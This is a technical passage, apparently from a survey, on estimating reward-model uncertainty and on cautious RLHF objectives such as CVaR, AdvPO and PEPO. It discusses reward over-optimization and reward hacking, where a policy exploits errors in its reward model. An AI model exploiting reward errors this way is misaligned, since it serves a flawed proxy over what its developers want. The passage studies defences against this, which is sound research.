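where $p$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The weight $w$ is largest, at one quarter, for evenly matched pairs and close to zero for pairs with an obvious winner, which reveal little about the size of the gap. The standard deviation of a new response's reward is

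$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

An example with two features shows why $u$ grows away from the training data. Suppose the first feature is clarity and the second is the use of tables. In 96 evenly matched comparisons, the two responses differ by 1 in clarity and not at all in their use of tables. With λ = 1, the entry of $H$ for clarity is 1 + 96/4 = 25, and the entry for tables stays at 1. The variance of a response is then

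$$\frac{z_1^2}{25} + z_2^2.$$

Reply A, with embedding (1, 0), has a standard deviation of 0.2, and reply B, with embedding (1, 2), has a standard deviation of 2.0. The whole difference comes from the second feature, the use of tables, which no comparison tested. Doubling B's value for that feature to 4 would roughly double its standard deviation. Another 96 comparisons between replies that differ only in the use of tables, by 1, would reduce B's standard deviation from 2.0 to 0.45.

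For a choice between two responses, the relevant uncertainty is the formula evaluated at $z-z'$ instead of $z$. Using $z$ alone would add uncertainty to every response from any component that all embeddings share, even though no comparison can test that component and it doesn't affect any decision.

After one pass through the network, the head needs one multiplication by a square matrix with one row per embedding entry. For 2,048 entries, this takes about 4 million multiplications, a small fraction of the number in the pass itself. A curvature matrix for all the weights of a billion-parameter network would have $10^{18}$ entries, so developers apply the method only to the last layer or to an adapter.

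The estimate measures epistemic uncertainty, but it treats the embedding as correct. If the network maps an answer with invented citations to the same point as one with real citations, both get the same uncertainty. The Laplace approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior, so it misses very different reward functions that fit the data equally well. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights $w$ so that updating $H$ takes less computation. Every comparison then counts at least four times as much as it should, so a developer has to use data to adjust the width of the bounds.

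### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units. Developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. With Monte Carlo dropout, they keep it on during scoring, run the model several times and treat the variation in the scores as epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the final layer, so the model computes the embedding only once for all 20 random masks. Applying the method to an existing reward model requires no further training. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it this way to decide which score gaps are too small to count, and then group the responses into a few reward levels.

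The spread can be misleading, as the two-feature example shows. If each unit has probability $q$ of being off, and the remaining scores are scaled up to compensate, the variance of a linear head's score is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i (\theta_i z_i)^2.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of comparisons. In the example, no comparisons tested the use of tables, so the most probable weight for tables is 0. If clarity has a weight of 1 and $q$ is 0.1, both responses get a standard deviation of 0.33, and the unfamiliar one looks no riskier than the familiar one. Dropout deeper in the network is more complicated, but the spread still depends on a rate that the developer picks. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and kept whichever worked best on validation data.

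### Heads that output a spread

A reward model can also output a variance along with a mean, as in the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning. Such a model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. A survey of uncertainty in language models by Zhang and colleagues classifies this variance as aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects ambiguity in human judgments, and contrasts it with the epistemic uncertainty that Bayesian reward models capture.

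The distinction matters most for unfamiliar responses, because nothing in the loss makes the predicted standard deviation grow where there are no data. If raters agreed about every short answer in the training set, the network may predict agreement about a strange long one too. An ensemble of such heads can cover both kinds of uncertainty. The variances they predict measure disagreement among raters, and the differences between their means measure uncertainty due to missing data.

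Quantile heads don't assume a bell curve. Each output estimates the value below which a given share τ of the rewards should fall. When training on ratings, the loss is τ per point if the estimate is too low and 1 − τ per point if it is too high. In the earlier example, 60% of people rate a response 2 and 40% rate it 5, so the median is 2. For τ = 0.9, an estimate of 2 gives an average loss of 0.4 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.08, and an estimate of 5 gives 0.6 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.18, so training moves the output to 5. Together, this output and the median show that the ratings are split. Hahami and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which quantile regression learned reward distributions with several peaks. However, extreme quantiles need many ratings, and quantile heads extrapolate as unreliably as variance heads.

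### Asking a judge more than once

When a language model grades responses, a developer can sample its score for the same response several times and record the results. The spread of the scores depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At temperature zero the spread nearly disappears, although the model has no more information about the response's quality. A model that misses an invented citation will also give much the same score every time. Repeated scoring therefore measures how stable the model's score is, not epistemic uncertainty about the reward or disagreement between people.

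Varying the judge's input is more informative. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier reward model, PIRA, that averages its scores over several versions of the evaluation instructions. If a developer keeps the separate scores, their spread shows how much the result depends on the wording and possibly on how an ambiguous objective is interpreted. Judges from different model families are closer to a real ensemble, though their training data may be similar.

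Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, because each sample can involve a long chain of reasoning. A less compute-intensive option is to read the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. If it puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 2, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is about 1. Another is to ask the judge directly for a confidence level. Both outputs need checking against people's judgments before anyone treats them as probabilities.

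### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ensembles take more compute to run than a single reward model, which led researchers at Google DeepMind to a method that keeps some of an ensemble's benefit but loses the spread of scores across its members. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints. They then average the models' weights to get a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

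Averaging the networks' weights works here because fine-tuning from a shared starting point leaves those weights close together. When the weights of two such networks are averaged in some proportion, the resulting model is at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies in the same proportion. This does not hold for networks trained separately from scratch, where averaging normally produces a useless model. The method therefore cannot combine separately pretrained models, whose disagreement would be the most informative.

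Ramé and colleagues also explain why averaging weights might beat averaging scores. In their simplified two-layer model, each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to $p_j$, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to $p_j^2$, because the feature has to appear in both layers. With weight averaging, a feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution, but one that a tenth of runs learn drops from 0.1 to 0.01. This is useful when rare features are memorized mistakes, but it would be harmful if only a few runs had learned to recognize a real fault.

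When a quarter of the training labels were reversed, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the false labels than an ensemble that averaged scores. It also did better on summaries from other policies, but by no more than about two percentage points. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the weight-averaged model as its reward beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the same language model that had labelled the training data. The true reward still fell eventually, but later than with a single model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak reward.

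The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among the rewards that Google used to train its open-weight Gemma 3 models. A weight-averaged model is less sensitive to random variation in a single training run, but it returns only one number per response. A developer who wants to know where the original models disagreed has to keep and run all of them.

### How the methods compare

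*RewardUQ* tested four of these methods under the same conditions: 20 small heads on a frozen network, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout method used a policy fine-tuned directly on comparisons and derived the reward from how far the policy's probabilities had moved from the reference model's. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They measured performance on the RewardBench benchmark.

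The comparison used two measures of calibration. The first, expected calibration error, groups predictions of similar probability and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. If a model gives 80% to a group of pairs and is right on 70%, that group's error is 0.1. The second measure applies to the bounds and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Bounds from 0 to 1 would pass this test but be useless, so the comparison also needs a measure that penalizes wide ones.

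For this, the researchers call a prediction confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $C_T$ the share of all pairs on which it is confident and right, and $C_F$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{a+\alpha(1-a)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-a)+\alpha a}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

With α = 0 the score would ignore overall accuracy, and with α = 1 it would simply be $C_T - C_F$. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

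| | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70% | 40% | 5% | 0.41 |
| Bolder model | 75% | 60% | 15% | 0.38 |
| Bolder model with intervals of zero width | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.31 |

The cautious model does better despite its lower accuracy because so few of its errors are confident. A model that was never confident would score zero.

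The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. The methods differed little in calibration. For the two network sizes the researchers examined closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. Across all settings, the error of the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on a general-purpose network of 32 billion parameters.

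The network's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble depend on a frozen embedding, and both improved markedly when the network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. When the network was instead a general-purpose language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the embedding. Larger networks scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

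Starting from an existing reward model has a drawback. The formula for the Bayesian head accounts for the new comparisons but not for uncertainty about the features learned from the earlier 26 million. If the network learned from those earlier comparisons to use length as a proxy for quality, the bounds will be narrow around the wrong value. Good results on RewardBench would not rule this out, because its responses were not optimized against the model being tested.

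### Testing an estimate on the responses that training produces

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to the quality of an estimated reward distribution. It depends only on which of two responses scores higher, so it ignores the distribution's spread. It is also an average over ordinary responses, while training pushes the policy toward unusual ones. And the comparisons usually leave out pairs of equally good responses. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers. One popular reward model gave right answers scores from −1.3 to −19.3 and a wrong answer −18.8. A policy would learn from that variation, but benchmarks that always pair a good response with a bad one would miss most of it.

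A reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to how useful it is for training, even on the training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models, treating another reward model as the ground truth. In one setup, a reward model with 82.8% accuracy produced a policy with a win rate of 0.9%, while one with 77.8% accuracy produced a policy with a win rate of 73.3%. In another setup, the same two reward models produced policies with almost equal win rates, 62.8% and 64.2%.

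A better test would follow the policy as it trains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows one way to collect the evidence: every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the policy's current responses alongside the judge used for training. The training judge's score went on rising after the stronger judge's had peaked. The same checks could show whether an uncertainty estimate widens as the scores become less reliable. For each response, let $\hat\Delta$ be its estimated lead over a fixed reference response, $\Delta$ the lead according to the trusted judge on the same scale, and $u$ the stated standard deviation of the lead. Then

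$$t = \frac{\hat\Delta - \Delta}{u}$$

should have an average square of about 1 at every stage. If it is 1 at the start and 9 after 500 steps, the typical error has grown to three times the stated uncertainty, and the estimate has failed where training needed it.

The responses that optimization selects should be checked separately. A correct posterior mean does not overrate the winner, even among 10,000 candidates, so the average of $t$ over best-of-n winners should stay near zero as n grows. If the average is positive and rises with n, optimization is selecting for errors that the distribution does not account for. This check would also reveal mistakes shared by all ensemble members, which comparing the members cannot detect.

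The uncertainty estimate also has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. An estimate could correctly give high uncertainty to every medical prompt and low uncertainty to every cooking prompt, yet be useless for choosing between two replies to the same question about a drug. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a similar problem in choosing between chains of reasoning, where methods that are well calibrated overall often fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to a single question. Developers should measure the correlation between $u$ and the size of the error within each prompt, and check that $u$ predicts error better than a trivial measure such as response length.

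A single trusted judge can test only epistemic uncertainty. If the spread is meant to describe disagreement between people, testing it requires having many raters judge each of the policy's new responses and comparing their split with the predicted one.

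## Conservative objectives: from a distribution to a cautious policy

Developers who trust their estimate of reward uncertainty must still decide how it should change training. A conservative objective, also called pessimistic, lowers the value of responses or policies whose reward is uncertain. The simplest kind turns each response's reward distribution into an effective reward, a single cautious score that replaces the usual one in training. Developers can instead keep a set of plausible reward functions until they choose the policy, which takes more work but can lead to a different policy.

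### One cautious score per response

Suppose ten reward models score the same response on a shared scale. Eight give it 1 and two give it −1, perhaps because those two recognize a flaw that the others miss. Several rules could turn the ten scores into one:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Worst member | −1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.28 |
| 25% quantile | 1 |
| Average of the worst 25% | −0.6 |

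Coste and colleagues tried the first three kinds of rule on ensembles in 2023. The quantile does badly in this example because 80% of the members give a score of 1, so the 25% quantile is also 1, which is above the mean and unaffected by the two scores of −1. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that a quantile, which financial analysts call value at risk, doesn't depend on how bad the cases below it are. They prefer the average of those cases, called conditional value at risk or CVaR. The worst quarter of the ten members consists of the two scores of −1 and half of a score of 1, so the CVaR is (−2 + 0.5)/2.5, or −0.6.

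Hahami and colleagues derive the first three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who replaces the developer's distribution $p$ over a response's reward with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a KL cost for the change. The cautious score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, and let $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting $Q^*$ into the total gives

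$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C.$$

The KL divergence on the right is zero when $Q = Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the adversary chooses $Q^*$ and the score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

With β = 1 and the ten scores above, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 20% to 65%, which lowers the expected reward to −0.30. Adding the penalty of 0.47 for this change gives a score of 0.18, calculated from the unrounded values.

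When β is very high, changing the distribution costs too much, and the score approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst member, and the score approaches the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For any other distribution this variance rule is an approximation, and it can be a poor one:

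| β | Exact score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 1 the variance rule is not cautious enough, because it treats spread above and below the mean alike even though the two low scores are 1.6 below the mean and the others are only 0.4 above it. At β = 0.1 it is far too cautious. Its score of −2.6 is lower than any member's, so no reweighting of the ten scores could have a mean that low.

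Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula depends heavily on rare low scores, which are hard to estimate from a few members. The formula also tends to give too high a score in small samples. Suppose one in five plausible reward models would give a response a low score. Five members drawn at random will include none of these models 33% of the time, and then every rule in the first table gives the response a score of 1.

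The same β can set both the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, so developers have one fewer setting to tune. Hahami and colleagues use this as their default but note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. The default can produce extreme scores. With β = 0.1, reply A (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.2) scores 0.8. Reply B (mean 1.2, standard deviation 2) scores −18.8, which is ten standard deviations below its mean, and nobody could check whether B's distribution is normal that far out. B scores higher than A only when β is above 9.9.

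### When uncertainty should raise the score

If a helper replaces the adversary and shifts the distribution to raise the expected reward, with the same penalty for shifting it, the formula becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is the optimistic rule that scored an uncertain response above its mean in the earlier comparison with a KL-penalized objective. For the ten-member ensemble with β = 1, it gives 0.81 instead of the mean of 0.6.

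The rule comes from assuming that the response was optimal and asking which response the policy would have written. This assumption changes beliefs about the reward as well as the choice of response. In the example, it lowers the probability of a reward of −1 from 20% to 3%, even though choosing a response doesn't make it good. Maximizing expected return changes only the policy, not the distribution over rewards, so it scores each response by its mean reward.

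Optimism is useful for gathering data. A response that could be excellent or terrible is worth showing to raters, because a bad one uses up only one comparison and a good one may reveal an improvement that a cautious policy would never have tried. But during deployment, the user suffers the consequences of a bad response.

### How errors on different responses go together

Both the cautious and the optimistic rules look at one response at a time, so they ignore how the rewards of different responses are related. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and a policy can write any of three new replies or mix them:

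| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reply C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If developers first replace each reply's two rewards with the lower one, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.9, and the policy writes C. If they compare whole policies under each reward function, the even mix of A and B is better, because it earns an average of 1 whichever function is correct. For any policy π,

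$$\min_R\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_R R(y)\Big].$$

The left side is policy-level caution, in which the adversary must pick one reward function for everything the policy writes. The right side is response-level caution, in which the adversary can use function 2 whenever the policy writes A and function 1 whenever it writes B. Under response-level caution, the mix seems to be worth 0, although neither function gives it that value.

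Reward errors can also be correlated across prompts. Suppose a system answers 10,000 prompts, each with either a safe reply (mean reward 1.0, standard deviation 0.2) or a risky one (mean 1.2, standard deviation 2). If all the errors are independent, the average reward from always choosing the risky reply has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Its worst 5% of cases average 1.16, against 1.00 for always choosing the safe reply. If instead one error in the reward model affects every risky reply equally, and another affects every safe reply equally, the worst 5% average −2.93 for the risky replies and 0.59 for the safe ones. A response-level rule gives the risky reply the same score in both situations.

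Whether hedging between A and B is desirable depends on whether the developer wants to protect the average across conversations, which calls for policy-level caution, or each conversation, which calls for response-level caution. Suppose the replies are three ways of explaining fractions, and nobody knows whether A or B works. An assistant that always uses A might fail every pupil. A mix of A and B can fail only half of them, and their results would show which explanation works. But under either reward function, that half gets a reply worth 0, while C would have given each of them 0.9. If a reward of 0 meant a harmful dose of medicine, C would be the better choice despite its lower average.

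Policy-level caution can also produce one score per response, but nobody could compute that score from the response alone. With a KL penalty, the cautious policy is the optimal policy for a weighted average of the plausible reward functions, with the weights that the adversary would choose. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often and β = 0.1, the adversary weights the two functions equally. This gives A, B and C scores of 1, 1 and 0.9, and the policy writes A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time. Under response-level caution, it would write C more than 99.9% of the time. If the reference model instead writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the adversary puts 57% of the weight on function 2, and the scores change to 0.86, 1.14 and 0.9 even though the plausible reward functions are the same.

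### Planning against a set of reward functions

Objectives that keep a set of reward functions come from research on robots. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that a designer writes down, $\tilde r$, as evidence about the reward $r^*$ that the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

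$$p(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(c\;\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\mid \tilde r\,]\big),$$

where ξ is the path that a robot following $\tilde r$ takes in that environment, and $c$ measures how skilled the designer is. If the environment contains no lava, the path is the same whatever value the true reward gives to lava, so the posterior leaves that value open.

The researchers tried two versions of planning for the worst of several functions drawn from this posterior. The first picks the worst function for the whole path, and the second picks the worst for each step. Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of water. If one function gives lava −10 and water 0, and another gives the reverse, the path is worth −10 in the first version and −20 in the second. The second version is more pessimistic than any single function justifies, but it worked substantially better in their tests. They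 suggest this is because they used few samples. The first version works only if a single sample gives every dangerous kind of ground a low value, while in the second, different samples can do this for different kinds. Extra caution about each step or response can therefore make up for a poor approximation of the posterior.

Both versions also need a reference point, and the choice can determine which reply wins. In the table of three replies, subtracting A's reward from every entry turns A into (0, 0), B into (−2, 2) and C into (−1.1, 0.9). A then has the best worst case, and mixing in B or C lowers it. Subtracting B's reward instead makes B the winner. The system defaults to the reference when it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot tends to stay put when unsure if its starting position is the reference. In their tests, the best reference was the average behaviour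 in the designer's own environment, which they attribute to the similarity between that environment and the test environments.

Planning for the worst case alone can be too cautious. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their own method maximizes a mixture of the average and the tail:

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^\pi(R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V^\pi(R)\big],$$

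where $V^\pi(R)$ is the policy's return under reward function $R$, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ averages the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. With λ = 1 this is the posterior mean, and with λ = 0 only the tail matters. Finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. CVaR avoids this problem because of another way to write it,

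$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_s\Big(s - \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s-X,\,0)\big]\Big),$$

which turns the whole task into a linear program when the environment is finite and known. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous environments whose dynamics are unknown.

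In one test, a machine ages through four states, and in each state its owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially for an old machine. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and looked at the worst 1%. The policy optimized for the mean reward never replaces parts. The policy optimized for the worst 1% always replaces them in the last state and replaces them with some probability in the second and third. Randomizing hedges between reward functions that make neglect expensive and those that make replacement expensive. Policies between these two extremes had slightly lower expected return than the mean-reward policy but did much better in the worst 1%.

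A second test shows how much the reference matters. A demonstrator walked only on white squares, which left the penalty for red squares uncertain. When the researchers measured a policy by its own return, the cautious robot took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. When they measured the policy's advantage over the demonstrator, the robot avoided red entirely, because any penalty for red would lower its return but not the demonstrator's.

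### Cautious training for language models

Adversarial policy optimization, which Zhang and colleagues call AdvPO, brings policy-level caution to RLHF. It uses the uncertainty estimate that they compute from a reward model's last layer. A response with embedding $e$ has reward $\phi^\top e$, and the true weights φ could lie anywhere in a region around the fitted weights $\hat\phi$. The objective is

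$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an acceptable answer, such as one that a rater preferred, $M$ summarizes the embeddings in the preference data, and $b$ sets the size of the region. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The adversary's best choice lowers the value by exactly

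$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

This penalty depends on the average of the embeddings, so errors in different responses can cancel. In the earlier example with two features, clarity and tables, the comparisons had tested clarity but not tables. Suppose $M$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal, $b$ is 1 and the reference embedding is (1, 0). Half of a policy's replies have many tables, (1, 2), and half have unusually few, (1, −2). Measured against the reference, each reply on its own would get a penalty of 2. The average embedding is (1, 0), so AdvPO's penalty is 0. If tables turn out to be worse than expected, the replies with few tables are better than expected by the same amount that the others are worse, so the policy's average reward doesn't change.

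Zhang and colleagues compared policies in pairs, with GPT-4 and people as judges. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, leaving out ties:

| Opponent | Assistant conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
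| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

AdvPO beat PPO when both had the same reference responses, which suggests that caution helped. The third row comes closest to comparing policy-level with response-level caution, but only AdvPO had reference responses in that comparison. The last row shows how much those responses mattered for summaries. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses a formula to find the adversary's reward, and reports better worst-case performance than an earlier method, ORPO, in several environments.

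Developers can also build the adversary into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model $r$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best-of-}n})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + w\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $y_{\text{best-of-}n}$ is the response that $r$ currently ranks highest among $n$ draws, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on human comparisons, and $w$ is a weight. Each step lowers the scores of the responses that selection favours, unless the comparisons support those scores. The result is an ordinary reward model with one score per response, but its scores already allow for what a policy would exploit. In best-of-n on a summarization task, it raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

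PPO also performed well with this reward model when the researchers removed the KL penalty, although the policy moved far from its starting point. They argue that a KL penalty penalizes good responses too heavily when the reference model rarely produces them. Their guarantee still covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the preference data.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combine an ordinary reward $\hat r$ with the worst of a set $S$:

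$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r\,] + (1-\lambda)\min_{r\in S}\mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

The set has five heads on a shared network. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation for a response supplies $\hat r$. The formula takes the minimum after averaging over responses, so it describes policy-level caution. But the paper's analysis discusses training on the lowest of the five scores for each response, which is response-level caution.

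They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and measured its accuracy on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. With λ = 0.4, accuracy was 0.99 points higher than with ordinary training (λ = 1) after 200 steps and 2.42 points higher after 800. With λ = 0.6, the gains were 1.40 and 2.03 points. Training on the lowest of the five scores gave higher accuracy than training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

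Some of this gain may come from a weaker training signal. In another test, the researchers replaced all the scores with random numbers. Performance fell most when they trained on the random scores directly, less when they used the lowest of several, and least when every reward was zero. The lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.67 rather than 1, so taking the minimum brings rewards closer to a constant. That limits the damage from a useless reward model even if the spread of scores contains no information about which responses the model misjudges. A stronger KL penalty might have a similar effect.

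### Caution without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and fits this implicit reward to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

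*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can fail when data is limited. If each response appears in only one comparison and the policy is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap between the two responses grows without limit. A policy can widen this gap by giving every rejected response a probability near zero. The preferred responses can also become very unlikely, leaving nearly all the probability on responses that nobody compared. Changing β can slow this but not prevent it.

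Their remedy is to bring back an explicit reward model and train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's, by minimizing the squared difference. The cautious version uses a family of reward models and maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference policy, which is policy-level caution. They prove that adding one more KL term to the matching loss achieves the same thing, so training remains almost as simple as DPO. The method did about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased.

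*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of policies instead. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly conservative form of the DPO loss. To answer a prompt, the system adjusts the policies' probabilities so that their implicit rewards share a common zero point, then samples each response with probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability that any policy gives it.

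Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, another gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and no adjustment is necessary. The minimums are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The third is half their total, so the system writes the third response half the time, although neither policy ranks it first. Averaging the two policies would produce it only 20% of the time. This response-level caution favours the response on which the policies agree.

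The system can sample from this distribution by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In the example, it accepts 40% of draws, so it needs 2.5 draws per answer on average. The more the policies disagree, the longer an answer takes. Barla and colleagues suggest that when too many draws fail, a system could respond "I don't know". For their larger experiments, they used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

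Their main theorem concerns how well the data must cover the possible responses. For a policy $\pi^*$ that the developer would like to match, they define

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the comparisons. If $\pi^*$ always writes a response that makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. The guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest such value for any policy, which is a million if some response makes up only a millionth of the data. PEPO's error bound depends only on $C^*$ and shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ with $N$ comparisons. Earlier cautious versions of DPO have similar guarantees but must know or approximate $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, which is often impossible when the responses came from another company's model.

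The theorem assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, and requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of responses. A language model has astronomically many possible responses, so the theorem supports the idea more than it predicts performance. In experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. PEPO's best win rates were 76.1% on a Llama model and 87.2% on a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier cautious methods. Two or three policies were enough, and on two of the models, using more made the results worse because each policy then learned from less data.

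### What caution costs

A cautious system avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. If safe replies average 1.0 points and risky ones 1.2, a system that always chooses the safe reply gives up an average of 0.2 points per reply. This loss can persist because if the policy never writes risky replies, nobody judges them, and the uncertainty that made the system avoid them never shrinks. The researchers expect that asking the designer about such cases will be essential.

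Developers also have to choose how cautious to be. Brown and colleagues compare a car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down, while the robot can reasonably carry on. The right level of caution depends on how bad a mistake would be, which Bradley-Terry rewards do not measure. Yan and colleagues tried six values of λ and compared average accuracy on benchmarks, which is a sensible way to pick a setting for general ability but reveals little about rare, serious failures.

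The set of reward functions matters at least as much as the setting. If the set is too broad, caution doesn't help. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that no policy can do well in the worst case if the set contains both a reward function and its reverse. In an example with two states, only one state gives reward, but it could be either. The best policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable reward, whichever state it is.

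If the set is too narrow, even its worst case may be too favourable. Suppose five reward models all overrate padded answers by 2 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the five scores is on average only 0.23 below their mean, so a padded answer is still overrated by about 1.77 points. Policy-level caution has the same weakness, because every reward function available to the adversary contains the same mistake.

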